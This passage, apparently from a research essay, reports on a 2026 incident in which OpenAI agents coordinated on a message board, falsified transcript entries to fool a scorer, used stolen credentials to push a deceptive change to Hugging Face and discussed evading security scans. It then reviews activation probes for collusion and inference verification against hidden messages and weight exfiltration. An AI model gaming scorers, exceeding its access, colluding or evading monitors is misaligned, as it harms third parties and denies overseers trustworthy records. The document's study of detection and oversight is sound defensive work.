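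The transcripts were enough to reconstruct who had coordinated the work, how discoveries spread and when agents joined the attack. The agents' reasoning was especially useful for establishing their motives. The AI readers classified 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and found that 97 were interested in the scorer. The reviewers had no time to check these classifications closely, but messages alone would have given them much less evidence.

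### Unreliable readers

Wijk and colleagues call their AI readers "often-unreliable". One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the reviewers did not notice for some time. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The readers also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to follow, and often failed to highlight the most important findings.

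The AI readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a harmless-sounding description. The first AI reader did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

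This error matters more than a missed line of text because it affects what the auditor counts as misconduct. It would also be hard to correct by adding readers with the same bias. If each reader misses 20% of deceptive acts, three readers with independent errors would all miss the same act only 0.8% of the time, but three with identical errors would still all miss it 20% of the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also made up about 5% of the agents involved in the incident. The reviewers saw no sign that it lied in its analysis, but could not be confident they would have noticed a lie. They thought a human with enough time would have avoided most of its errors. A company that wants to rely on AI readers could measure how often they fail by testing them on transcripts that people have already examined carefully.

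### What the reviewers did not have

The reviewers estimated how complete their transcripts were by taking 100 random messages from the board and searching the transcripts for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of activity on the board. But most transcripts had small gaps, so the set covered a little over 90% of what these agents did there. A sample of 100 leaves a margin of error of several percentage points, but the method is useful because it checks the transcripts against the messages on the board.

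This check could not reveal communication that never reached the main board. Agents had also left messages elsewhere in the shared service and exchanged files through outside websites. The reviewers' searches suggested that these channels carried a small minority of the traffic. But OpenAI had found most of the transcripts by searching for the main board's address, so it would probably have missed any agent that used only other channels.

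The transcripts didn't include times for individual actions, so the reviewers estimated them and tested their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. The reviewers saw no evidence that the transcripts were redacted, but they had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and relied on its assurance that they were not.

OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. By 19 July, agents had gained enough control over the underlying system to edit or delete messages, so the copy may not match what was originally posted. The reviewers thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board significantly, because the agents had little reason to and earlier attempts seemed to have failed, but the reviewers could not rule it out.

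### False entries

In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, the agents falsified the record of an action or its result. All the examples the reviewers found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' reasoning suggested that they wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people.

The true number is probably higher, because the AI readers missed some known cases, including false entries by the agent that had started the board. If they found 80% of the affected transcripts, the total would be 120, or about 9%.

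The reviewers could not rule out more skilful falsification that left no trace in the transcript. They thought it unlikely, because agents that progressed from crude tests to perfect concealment would probably have left some attempts of intermediate quality, and the reviewers found none. The agents also had to take preparatory steps that remained visible. An auditor who finds such steps can treat everything after them as unverified, even if later entries look normal.

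Many agents also wanted to remove older entries from their transcripts. The reviewers found no successful attempts in the period they examined, which ended on 13 July.

Wijk and colleagues found false entries in transcripts that OpenAI had given them, which appears to contradict OpenAI's own report. That report states that none of the observed attempts to manipulate records of agents' actions affected the logs that OpenAI's graders or monitors see. The two reports came out on the same day, and neither resolves the difference. OpenAI may have meant different logs, or that agents did not alter entries after the system had stored them.

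Preventing later changes to a log is not enough, because an entry may have been false when it arrived. The owner also has to record actions with a system that the agent cannot influence, or compare the transcript with evidence from elsewhere. Hugging Face's own investigation provided such evidence. It had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account that OpenAI's responders had traced.

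An audit's measured accuracy therefore applies only when the transcripts are accurate. The detector in the first section caught 90% of hidden exchanges. If 7% of transcripts, chosen at random, had been falsified to hide the misconduct, the detector would catch about 84%. But agents would not falsify transcripts at random. In the first section's example, ten of 10,000 conversations contained a hidden exchange. If agents falsified 7% of those transcripts, or 700, they could include all ten, and the detector would catch none of them.

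### Warnings before the attack

Agents had been leaving each other messages for almost two months before the attack. An agent left the first one on 12 May during a training run, asking for a file it could not find. OpenAI's account shows that its staff had several chances to stop them.

| Date in 2026 | What staff or security tools noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Agents continued to use the board |
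| 27 June | A security tool detected suspicious network activity, and responders traced it to agents using a board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents put the shared service out of action, and responders found that someone had gained administrator access | OpenAI replaced the service, fixed the known flaws and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July |
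| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual requests from accounts linked to the service | Responders began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later |

The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, and the company announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. OpenAI connected the incident to its own agents on 20 July.

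None of the alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July came from a program that read the agents' reasoning. OpenAI already had such monitors, but had used them mainly for its internal coding agents and not for research runs like these. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI made the estimate already knowing what the monitor had to find.

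OpenAI also went back through the agents' reasoning from one older training run, which nobody had checked for unauthorised communication, and found that serious cases had increased sharply as training went on.

OpenAI had enough evidence to stop the agents, but some of it was in transcripts that no monitor was reading, and some was in alerts that staff had read and misjudged. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board, or did not realise its significance, when they dealt with the outage in early July. Missing records do not explain why the attack went ahead, but they made the later investigation harder.

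Outside commentators have mostly blamed OpenAI's response. IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) quotes a critic who argues that the security team clearly knew agents were exploiting the service but did not add enough monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Better monitoring would have alerted staff earlier, but they might have dismissed the alert, as they did on 27 June.

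OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false. This makes it harder to dismiss a warning that nobody understands, but it also makes false alarms more disruptive. The first section's detector raised about 109 flags, roughly 100 of them false. Spending 30 minutes on each would take about 55 hours, and any false flag that staff could not resolve in that time would interrupt legitimate work.

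An agent's run can continue long after a monitor raises an alert. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) cites another OpenAI case, in which an agent contacted an outside chatbot. A monitor flagged the contact within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

### Protecting the records from the agents

Rein, a METR researcher, argued in October 2026 that companies should treat the systems that record and display agents' behaviour as critical to security. He also recommended treating everything an agent produces, including its transcript and reasoning, as untrusted input. Untrusted input is a computer security term for data that an attacker may have written to mislead or take over the program that reads it.

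The recommendation therefore covers how transcripts are displayed and read, as well as how they are stored. A program that displays a transcript could leave something out or show it incorrectly, even if the stored copy is accurate. An AI reader could also follow instructions that an agent has planted in the text.

According to OpenAI, on 19 July agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the security tool that had raised the alarm a few hours earlier. OpenAI does not report that the agents used the sensor credentials to interfere with the tool. But a company that keeps credentials for its monitoring tools where its agents can reach them is relying on the agents not to use them.

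OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents also had weaknesses. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), from METR and Redwood Research, describes a three-week test in July and August. The two researchers had access to OpenAI's code, its monitors' instructions and about a dozen of its staff. They estimated how much of the agents' activity the system covered, examined whether agents could disable or evade it, and found several new vulnerabilities. Their 61-page report went to OpenAI and remains internal. The test covered the system as it was on 21 July, before OpenAI improved it.

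Anthropic also had this problem. In March, METR had published the results of a similar three-week test there, which revealed several new vulnerabilities. In both tests, people were looking for vulnerabilities, so the results do not show that agents had used them.

### How well agents conceal misconduct

According to Rein, current agents still seem fairly bad at hiding misconduct from people, because recent incidents left plenty of evidence in reasoning and logs. The Hugging Face case supports this, since agents described their plans in detail and the reviewers found only rare and weak examples of reasoning about how to avoid human detection. In one example, an agent considered not posting a method on the board, apparently because a rush of other agents using it could get the flaw fixed.

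Agents often discussed how to get past automated security scans at both OpenAI and Hugging Face, usually because a scan was blocking their next step. They also gave malicious files harmless-sounding descriptions, which could mislead people as well as programs.

How much the agents' openness should reassure an auditor depends on the reason for it. They worked hard to deceive a scorer that they believed would read their actions, but did not seem to expect it to read their reasoning. The reviewers were unsure why. It may be that OpenAI tries not to train its models on their reasoning, so they have had little reason to disguise it. The evidence therefore shows that these agents rarely tried to deceive human readers, but we can learn much less from it about how well they could.

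The known incidents are also a biased sample, because they exclude any agent that concealed its misconduct perfectly. And the advantage may be shrinking. On 2 December 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening in its tests of unreleased models. Auditors should therefore recheck monitors on each new model and not assume that a success rate from July still applies.

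The agents organised their own security. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages digitally. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages. The signatures would have made it harder for an overseer to pose as one of the agents, although one agent seems to have accepted a signature without checking it.

### Complete records that are hard to understand

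In September 2026, the AI company Emergence described simulated societies in which agents exchanged messages in a shorthand that people found hard to understand. More logging would not have helped, because the auditor already had every message.

Messages on the OpenAI agents' board could also be hard to interpret. Entries had a length limit, so agents packed task numbers, abbreviations and requests into a single line. Wijk and colleagues often needed a lot of surrounding context to interpret a message, while other agents seemed to understand it immediately. The reviewers suggest that the agents understood each other because they were copies of the same or similar models, working on similar tasks.

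Shorthand like this is weak evidence of an attempt to hide something, since a length limit is enough to explain it. But an auditor can't certify messages that nobody understands. An owner could require agents to use ordinary language or a fixed format, and reject any other messages. The auditor can compare each message already in the log with what the sender had just done and what the receiver did next. The reviewers relied heavily on this method to reconstruct the July incident, but it works only if those actions were recorded accurately.

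## Detecting collusion from models' internal activations

The reviewers of the July attack could read the OpenAI agents' reasoning. A model's owner can also record its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. Activations depend on everything in the model's context, including private instructions and messages that the auditor never sees, so two agents can write the same harmless sentence while their activations differ.

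*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Kaplowitz and colleagues, 2026) used differences in models' internal activations to look for collusion. In one test, the method separated collusive conversations from honest ones almost perfectly. A paper from November 2026 argues that the method mostly detects which agents were told to collude, whether or not they did.

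### One score per agent

A probe is a simple classifier that takes activations as its input. An LLM processes each token in a series of steps called layers. Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model, has 64 layers, and each produces 5,120 numbers per token. A probe for one layer multiplies each number z by a weight d and adds up the results:

s = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₅₁₂₀d₅₁₂₀.

Researchers train the weights on agents they know to be colluders or honest. A high score means an agent's activations resemble those of the colluders in the training data.

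HELIOS, the framework that Rose and colleagues propose, applies a probe to a whole group of agents:

1. The agents talk, and the owner records each agent's activations at the last token of its public messages.
2. The probe turns each agent's activations into a score.
3. A group statistic combines the agents' scores into one number.
4. The monitor reports collusion if this number exceeds a threshold, which the owner sets to keep false alarms rare.

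The auditor needs the group statistic because it doesn't know which agents might be colluding. It has to search for a suspicious subgroup without treating every chance difference between honest agents as evidence of collusion.

### Combining the scores

One of the statistics, Deception Split, assumes that two of four agents are colluding. It sorts the scores from highest to lowest and subtracts the average of the bottom two from the average of the top two:

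S = ½(s₁ + s₂) − ½(s₃ + s₄).

Suppose honest agents' scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and four agents score 2.1, 1.7, 0.2 and −0.4. The top two average 1.9 and the bottom two −0.1, so the gap S is 2.0. There are six possible pairs of colluders, but the two highest scorers always produce the largest gap, so the monitor doesn't have to check the other five.

If the scores are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, this is a standard likelihood-ratio test. It compares how likely the scores are if the best-fitting pair is colluding with how likely they are if every agent is honest. The natural logarithm of the ratio is S²/(2σ²), which equals 2 here, so the scores are about 7.4 times as likely if that pair is colluding as if every agent is honest.

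This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the monitor chose the pair after seeing the scores. An honest pair chosen in advance would show a gap of 2.0 or more only 2.3% of the time. But four agents form six pairs, and when all four are honest, the largest of the six gaps reaches 2.0 about 13% of the time. Limiting false alarms to 1% would require a threshold of about 2.9, and the monitor would then not flag this group.

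If the number of colluders is also unknown, the monitor can compare groups of different sizes. For n agents and a group of the k highest scorers, let D be the gap between the group's average and everyone else's. The monitor chooses the k with the largest value of

k(n − k)D² / (2nσ²).

In the example, this is 2.0 for two colluders and 1.1 for three, so the pair fits better. With 100 agents, the monitor has to compare only 98 groups, one of each size from 2 to 99.

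Rose and colleagues acknowledge that real scores will generally not be independent. An owner would therefore have to set the threshold using real honest conversations. The researchers also tested four other statistics: the highest score, a combination of several measures of how the scores are spread, and two that use the agents' full activations.

### The NARCBench experiments

Rose and colleagues used their benchmark, NARCBench, to test four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run with full access to their activations. They trained the probes on committees of four agents that had to choose between two options, such as which of two patients should receive a liver. In the collusive version, two agents had secret instructions to push for the worse option and could first plan together in a private channel. In the honest version, no agent had such instructions.

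The researchers generated 50 collusive committees but kept only the 36 in which both colluders voted as instructed and their messages showed coordination. The best statistic reached an AUROC of 1.00 for every model on committees from fields absent from the training data.

The researchers then applied the probes, without retraining, to two other environments. One contained six kinds of task, including code reviews, stock recommendations and news reports. The other was blackjack, with 20 collusive games and 20 honest ones. In the collusive games, one agent tracked the cards and told a partner when to bet more, using a code that the two had invented before the game and that sounded like ordinary table talk.

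| Model | Six other tasks: best statistic | Six other tasks: worst statistic | Blackjack: best statistic | Blackjack: worst statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.93 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.86 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.40 |

The figures are AUROC scores. The scores for GPT-OSS-20B cover only three of the six tasks, because the model produced no usable examples of collusion in the other three.

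The blackjack scores of 0.99 to 1.00 come from the best statistic for each model, which an auditor would not know in advance. The choice matters little for Llama and Qwen, where every statistic worked. For GPT-OSS-20B, an auditor who had chosen Deception Split would have done worse than guessing.

The samples are also too small to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even a monitor that flags none of 20 honest games could have an underlying false-alarm rate of up to about 14%. On the six other tasks, the best statistic for Llama detected only 38% of collusive runs at a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%. When Rose and colleagues doubled the number of agents to eight, the best AUROC for Qwen stayed near 1.00 in blackjack but fell from 0.88 to between 0.64 and 0.74 on the six other tasks, depending on how many agents colluded.

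### Probes against transcript monitors

Rose and colleagues also asked Qwen3-32B and Claude Sonnet 5, a more powerful model from Anthropic, to judge the blackjack games from the table talk alone.

| Monitor | What the monitor had besides the table talk | Collusive games flagged, of 20 | Honest games flagged, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Nothing specific | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | A description of the threat | 3 | 0 |
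| Qwen3-32B | The description and examples of card counting | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Examples from the committees | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Nothing specific | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | A description of the threat | 19 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | The description and examples of card counting | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Examples from the committees | 11 | 0 |

Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* emphasises that Claude flagged every game without specific guidance. But Claude judged all 40 games correctly once it had a description and examples of card counting, so the table talk contained enough evidence. The probes' advantage was that they needed no examples of this kind of collusion. When Claude instead had examples from the committees, which the probes had also learned from, it caught only 11 of the 20 collusive games.

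All these agents had instructions to collude. To study collusion without instructions, Rose and colleagues used an environment designed by Shi, Zhang and Yang, in which two agents check each other's work. A software bug prevents the agents from sending enough information for a proper check, but in 229 of 480 episodes they approved the work anyway. Claude Sonnet 5 classified only 2 of those 229 episodes as containing written reasoning about colluding, in the agents' justifications or later reflections.

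This could mean that a transcript monitor would miss almost all such collusion, or that most of these agents made poor judgements and had no plan to write down. Rose and colleagues leave the question open. The probe results didn't settle it, because three of the five statistics were at chance and the best reached only 0.73. The researchers also simulated part of the July message-board incident, but only four agents in 1,152 runs posted a solution for others to use, too few for a reliable result.

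### Scoring before the vote

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, examined why the committee results were so good. They reused NARCBench's 50 committee scenarios and added agents that resembled colluders but behaved honestly. They then generated 2,500 committee discussions, mostly to score them against each other at a fixed false-alarm rate, and repeated the main tests on 1,476 simulated code reviews.

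They argue that a monitor can score well merely because the votes reveal which committees colluded. If researchers count collusion only when the colluders vote for their target, every positive example contains those votes. A rule that used no model and flagged any committee with a vote for the target reached an AUROC of 0.990.

The remedy is to score every attempt before the vote, including those that later fail. When this was done, the voting rule detected no collusion, and the AUROC of two LLM judges fell from 0.97 to 0.67. This test is also more useful, because an owner would want to stop collusion before the committee decides.

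It is unclear how much this problem affected NARCBench. Mohsin and Rahman state that its committee scores come from activations recorded after the vote. The NARCBench paper describes the activations in one appendix as coming from the three rounds of discussion before the vote, and in another as coming from the final phase, when the agents vote. A similar leak is possible in blackjack, which has no vote, because each message ends with a bet and the colluders bet differently from honest players.

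### Receiving an instruction and following it

The more serious objection is that all of NARCBench's colluding agents, and none of its honest ones, were instructed to collude. A probe could score perfectly by detecting that instruction rather than the agent's decision. Rose and colleagues varied the wording of the instructions and checked that a probe could not separate two random groups of honest agents. The comparison between honest groups couldn't expose this problem because neither group had been instructed to collude.

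Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction but refused to collude. These agents' prompts contained one extra sentence saying they had decided not to take part. A probe trained by NARCBench's method could not distinguish the refusers from colluders. Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt AcMAS, another published detector, and their version flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

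They then trained a second probe with refusers among its honest examples. It separated colluders from refusers perfectly, but it may have done so only by detecting the extra sentence. To test this, they removed the instruction and the private messages from the context and recomputed the activations for the same public messages. The AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61, and to between 0.75 and 0.80 in the code reviews and with two larger models, so the instruction accounted for most of the signal but not all.

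A third probe was trained only on agents that had identical prompts and could choose whether to collude, so it could not use differences in their instructions to tell colluding agents from the others.

| Training of the probe | AUROC, colluders against refusers | The same, with the instruction removed | Attempts caught before the vote at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| NARCBench's method | 0.46 | Not reported | 6% |
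| Refusers included as honest examples | 1.00 | 0.61 | 86% |
| Agents' free choices | 0.93 | 0.73 | 45% at best |

Removing the instruction also gives a probe an unfamiliar kind of input, which could lower its score for other reasons. But a separate comparison supports the same conclusion. The second probe flagged 59% of cases in which agents were told to collude but never did, compared with 90% of cases in which they did.

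Mohsin and Rahman did not test refusers in blackjack. In that game, too, the colluders had their instructions in context, so the near-perfect scores may reflect which agents were told to count cards rather than the use of a hidden code.

### How much the public messages reveal

Mohsin and Rahman also question comparisons between probes and transcript monitors. In 57% of their committee attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. Even a capable monitor that looks for biased arguments would find nothing in those attempts.

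To measure this, they used an LLM to label which option each message supported. Three people labelled a sample of 60 messages, and their majority label matched the LLM's on 97% of them. The researchers then trained a classifier on every agent's position in every round. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught only 5% of attempts, while the best probe caught 86%. They conclude that much of the probe's advantage comes from access to the instruction, which isn't in the public messages.

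The 5% is an upper limit only for monitors that rely on the agents' positions, although it is presented as a limit for transcript monitors in general. In the same test, a simple classifier that counted words caught 20% of attempts and an LLM judge caught 25%, so the messages must have contained other clues. The limit also doesn't explain NARCBench's blackjack results, since Claude could identify every collusive game from the table talk once it had suitable examples.

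### What remains of the detection claim

The activations contain some information about an agent's decision. On new scenarios, the probe trained on free choices separated agents that joined the collusion from agents that refused with an AUROC of 0.98. But the probe is not yet a good monitor, because in 10,000 conversations with 10 collusive ones, as in the first section's example, it would flag four or five of the collusive ones and about 100 honest ones. Its worst false alarms were for honest agents that had agreed to work together in private. Training it on more examples of agents that joined did not help.

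Probes can also respond to a goal that appears in no prompt. Mohsin and Rahman fine-tuned a model on colluders' replies, so that it pushed for the worse option without being told to. The probe trained with refusers distinguished these agents from agents fine-tuned on honest replies, with an AUROC of 0.995. It did almost as well on messages written before any agent had publicly argued for the worse option.

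But at its original threshold, this probe also flagged 21% of the groups fine-tuned on honest replies. The probe trained on free choices flagged none of those groups but caught only 14% of the collusive ones. The test covered ten scenarios. The probes may also have responded to traces of the colluders' writing style rather than to a goal.

Detecting an instruction is still useful if the owner doesn't know it is there, for example because an intruder planted it. The probe trained with refusers caught 70% of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In the example with 10 collusive conversations in 10,000, it would flag seven collusive conversations and about ten honest ones, few enough to investigate individually. But a flag would be a reason to examine the agent's context, not proof that it had colluded.

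Agents may also try to hide from a probe. When Mohsin and Rahman told the agents that someone was monitoring their activations, the share of attempts caught fell from 87% to 71%. When they also told the colluders to evade the monitor, it fell to 55%, although resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss. Agents trained to defeat the probe could be harder to catch, but Mohsin and Rahman did not test any.

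### Why the theorem still holds

This is consistent with the 2026 theorem, whose auditor knows the model but doesn't observe the live computation. That auditor could run its own copy of the honest model on the transcript and apply a probe to the copy's activations, but the theorem already covers this because it is a feasible test of the transcript. The live agent's activations can provide new evidence because the agent may have instructions or secrets that the copy lacks.

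Activation probes may miss hidden messages when agents can use tools. NARCBench's agents had no tools, so the model itself had to create and interpret the messages. If an agent used a separate program for this, the work would not appear in the model's activations. The probe would then have to detect the agent's decision to use the program, and current probes detect decisions least reliably. A low score therefore does not rule out a hidden exchange.

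### Access to every agent

HELIOS requires access to the activations of every agent in the group. Rose and colleagues point out that a company has this access when it runs all the agents itself on open-weight models, and that a developer has it for its own models. A company that rents a closed model over the internet usually does not.

Rival firms may refuse to share activations even if they can. A buyer's activations depend on its private context, so they could reveal the demand forecast the buyer is trying to protect. If both firms rent models from the same provider, it could run the probes and report only the result, but both firms would have to trust the provider.

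A firm can't use Deception Split in a negotiation between two agents, because the statistic compares suspected colluders with the rest of the group, and here there are no other agents. The firm can still apply a probe to its own agent and check whether the score is unusually high. Each model needs its own probe, since different models represent information differently.

### Agents that exchange internal state

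Some agents send each other internal state instead of text, so part of their exchange never appears in a text transcript. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026) reviews eighteen works on such methods. In several of them, one agent sends another its KV cache, the intermediate results that a model stores to avoid processing earlier text again. Sending the cache can save time and preserve details that a written summary would omit, but people can't read it.

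It also gives agents far more room to pass information. Liu estimates that a token of text conveys at most 15 to 17 bits, while the internal numbers for one token take up more than 40,000 bits. Much of that space may carry nothing useful, but the entropy of the visible words no longer limits how much agents can send.

*LCGuard* (2026) treats shared caches as a security risk because they can carry sensitive information from the sender's context, and proposes transforming them before sharing. The problem could also arise between organisations. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026) describes a design in which agents at different hospitals keep patient records local but send each other compact blocks of internal state. Liu recommends ordinary language when different organisations have to work together or people need to oversee the agents. An auditor who receives only text should therefore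 first establish that the agents had no other way to communicate.

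## Re-running a model to check how its messages were produced

The auditor in the 2026 theorem knows the model and both private contexts, but not the random choices behind each word. Inference verification makes it possible to check those choices (inference means running a trained model). Before an agent writes a message, its operator commits to the model, the input and the random numbers that will decide between possible words. Committing means fixing something so that nobody can change it unnoticed, for example by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the data. A verifier later recomputes some of the messages and compares the results with what the agent sent.

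### One word and three choices

Suppose an agent is about to accept an offer, and the model gives "Agreed" a probability of 0.5, "Deal" 0.3 and "Accepted" 0.2. A common way to choose is to lay these probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, draw a random number in that range, and pick the word whose segment contains it.

| Word | Probability | Random numbers that select it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |
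| Deal | 0.3 | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| Accepted | 0.2 | 0.8 to 1 |

If the committed number is 0.62, the word must be "Deal". An auditor who only reads the message would accept any of the three words, so the choice between them can carry up to 1.49 bits, their entropy. A verifier who knows the number would accept only "Deal", so the remaining entropy is zero.

A reader would not notice a dishonest sender that used each word as often as an honest one. But if the sender picks words without regard to the committed numbers, each word has a 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38% chance of matching its number. The chance that ten such words all match is about 1 in 16,000.

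The operator has to commit to the number before the agent writes. Otherwise, the operator could choose "Agreed" first and then produce a number below 0.5 to justify it.

### Why honest runs do not match exactly

A computer rounds the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the processor, the software and the batch size (the number of requests the server handles at once). *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one model on the same input produced 80 different outputs, even though the model always chose its most probable word.

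Suppose the committed number in the example is 0.7999. The operator's server calculates the boundary between "Deal" and "Accepted" as 0.8000 and outputs "Deal". The verifier's computer calculates it as 0.7998 and outputs "Accepted". Nobody has cheated, but the two texts would continue differently from here, so comparing whole messages would count one rounding error as many mismatches.

The verifier therefore gives the model the original text instead of having it write a new message. At each position, the verifier works out which word the committed numbers select, given the words the agent actually sent before it. This is also faster, because a model can process all positions of an existing text at once. Karvonen and colleagues put the throughput at three to five times that of writing new text.

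### Tolerating small differences

Token-DiFR measures how far each word was from being the correct choice. It relies on a common way of choosing words, in which the model gives each possible word a score, adds a random amount and picks the word with the highest total. A program generates all the random amounts from a single number, the committed seed.

| Word | Score (logarithm of its probability) | Committed random amount | Total | Distance from the winner |
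|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | −0.69 | 0.10 | −0.59 | 0.29 |
| Deal | −1.20 | 0.90 | −0.30 | 0 |
| Accepted | −1.61 | −0.30 | −1.91 | 1.61 |

If rounding typically changes a total by about 0.01, it could easily explain a word at a distance of 0.005, but not "Agreed" at 0.29. The verifier averages these distances over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average is higher than honest runs produce.

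Karvonen and colleagues tested three open-weight models, using about a million tokens for each of nine setups per model. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly, and where they differed there were usually only two or three candidates. Within 300 tokens, the method could detect that someone had compressed a model to save money, with an AUROC above 0.999. For the two smaller models, it needed 100 to 500 tokens to detect an incorrect seed, which is the test most similar to catching a sender that ignores the committed numbers. It was less reliable for the largest model when the operator and the verifier used different processors, and failed to detect a slight increase in the randomness of the model's choices.

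They also tested a check on compressed activations, which identified the compressed model from two tokens. But this check can't detect hidden messages by itself, because an operator could choose the words freely, run the correct model on the finished text and report activations that match perfectly.

### The capacity that remains

Any tolerance for ordinary rounding errors also gives a dishonest sender some room to hide information. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) calculated how much in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. They considered an intruder who controls the server that runs a model and hides the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, in its answers. In their design, a separate server logs every input, output and seed, and an isolated verification server recomputes a random sample.

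If the verifier would accept n different tokens at some position, the sender can hide at most log₂ n bits in its choice of token there. This limit holds for every method of hiding information in token choices, including methods not yet invented. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check left less than 0.5% of the original capacity for hidden information, so a theft that would otherwise take one day would take more than 200.

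The paper's abstract gives the false-alarm rate as below 1%, but its introduction gives 0.01%. The rate is per token, so a million honestly generated tokens could produce fewer than 10,000 false flags by the first figure, or about 100 by the second.

The 200-fold slowdown is relative to an intruder who can fill all the traffic with stolen data. Agents whose messages must look ordinary have less capacity even without the check, so the check reduces it by a smaller factor. Rinberg and colleagues also give an estimate that doesn't depend on the capacity without the check. About 2% of tokens were "branching points", where rounding could change which token was chosen. If two tokens are acceptable at each branching point and one everywhere else, the capacity is 0.02 × log₂ 2 = 0.02 bits per token.

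This estimate assumes that the receiver doesn't know the seed and that the sender has no time to search for wordings with more branching points. Rinberg and colleagues call it a very simplified model and point out that a carefully chosen prompt might create more branching points.

The table shows the totals for these capacities. The figure of 1 bit per token is only illustrative and assumes ordinary wording without a check. The figure of 17 bits is Liu's upper estimate of what one token of text can convey.

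| Capacity per token | In a negotiation of 500 tokens | In a million tokens | As plain text, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 500 bits | 1,000,000 bits | 125,000 characters |
| 0.085 bits (0.5% of 17 bits) | 43 bits | 85,000 bits | 10,600 characters |
| 0.02 bits | 10 bits | 20,000 bits | 2,500 characters |

At 0.02 bits per token, a million tokens could carry about a page of text, or 156 encryption keys of 128 bits. A rate this low protects well against the theft of a model whose weights take up a terabyte, since sending them out would take 400 trillion tokens. But a single negotiation of 500 tokens could still identify one of 1,000 missile silos, and 50 tokens could reveal a yes-or-no diagnosis.

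### Adding up weak evidence

A patient sender may depart from the committed numbers so rarely that no single message looks suspicious. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, measured how much honest variation such a sender could hide in. In honest replays of four models, 0.40% to 1.75% of tokens differed and 41% to 87% of responses contained at least one difference, so an alarm that went off at every difference would be useless.

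They also tried an alarm based on the most suspicious of Rinberg and colleagues' three token categories. It went off in at least 98% of honest series of 250 responses, but never for a sender that didn't know the seed. Rinberg and colleagues had left open how to combine the evidence from many tokens.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues' solution is a running score that starts at 1 and changes after each response. Suppose at most 10% of honest responses contain a mismatch too large to be a likely rounding error. A simple version of the monitor multiplies the score by 5.5 after a response with such a mismatch and by 0.5 after one without. For an honest sender, the average factor is

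0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.

An honest sender's expected score therefore never rises above 1, and a theorem by the mathematician Jean Ville shows that the chance of it ever reaching 200 is at most 1 in 200. If half of a dishonest sender's responses contain such a mismatch, the score typically reaches 200 after about 11 responses. The real monitor averages seven scores, each for mismatches above a different size. The chance of any false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs, including an allowance for errors in the estimated honest rates.

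In tests on 1,000 simulated series per model, the monitor raised no false alarms. It caught every sender that didn't know the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 responses. Senders that knew the seed could make their departures resemble rounding errors. The monitor still caught all of them for Qwen3-32B at 0.026 bits per token, after a median of 85 responses. It caught none within 250 responses for Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose honest runs vary more, even at 0.030 bits per token. If the 250 responses were as long as the honest ones, about 280 tokens each, they could have carried about 2,100 bits without an alarm.

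The limit on false alarms also assumes that the model receives the same kinds of prompts as when the researchers measured the honest rates. An operator can't rely on this in a negotiation, because the other company's agent writes part of the prompt.

### Removing the tolerance

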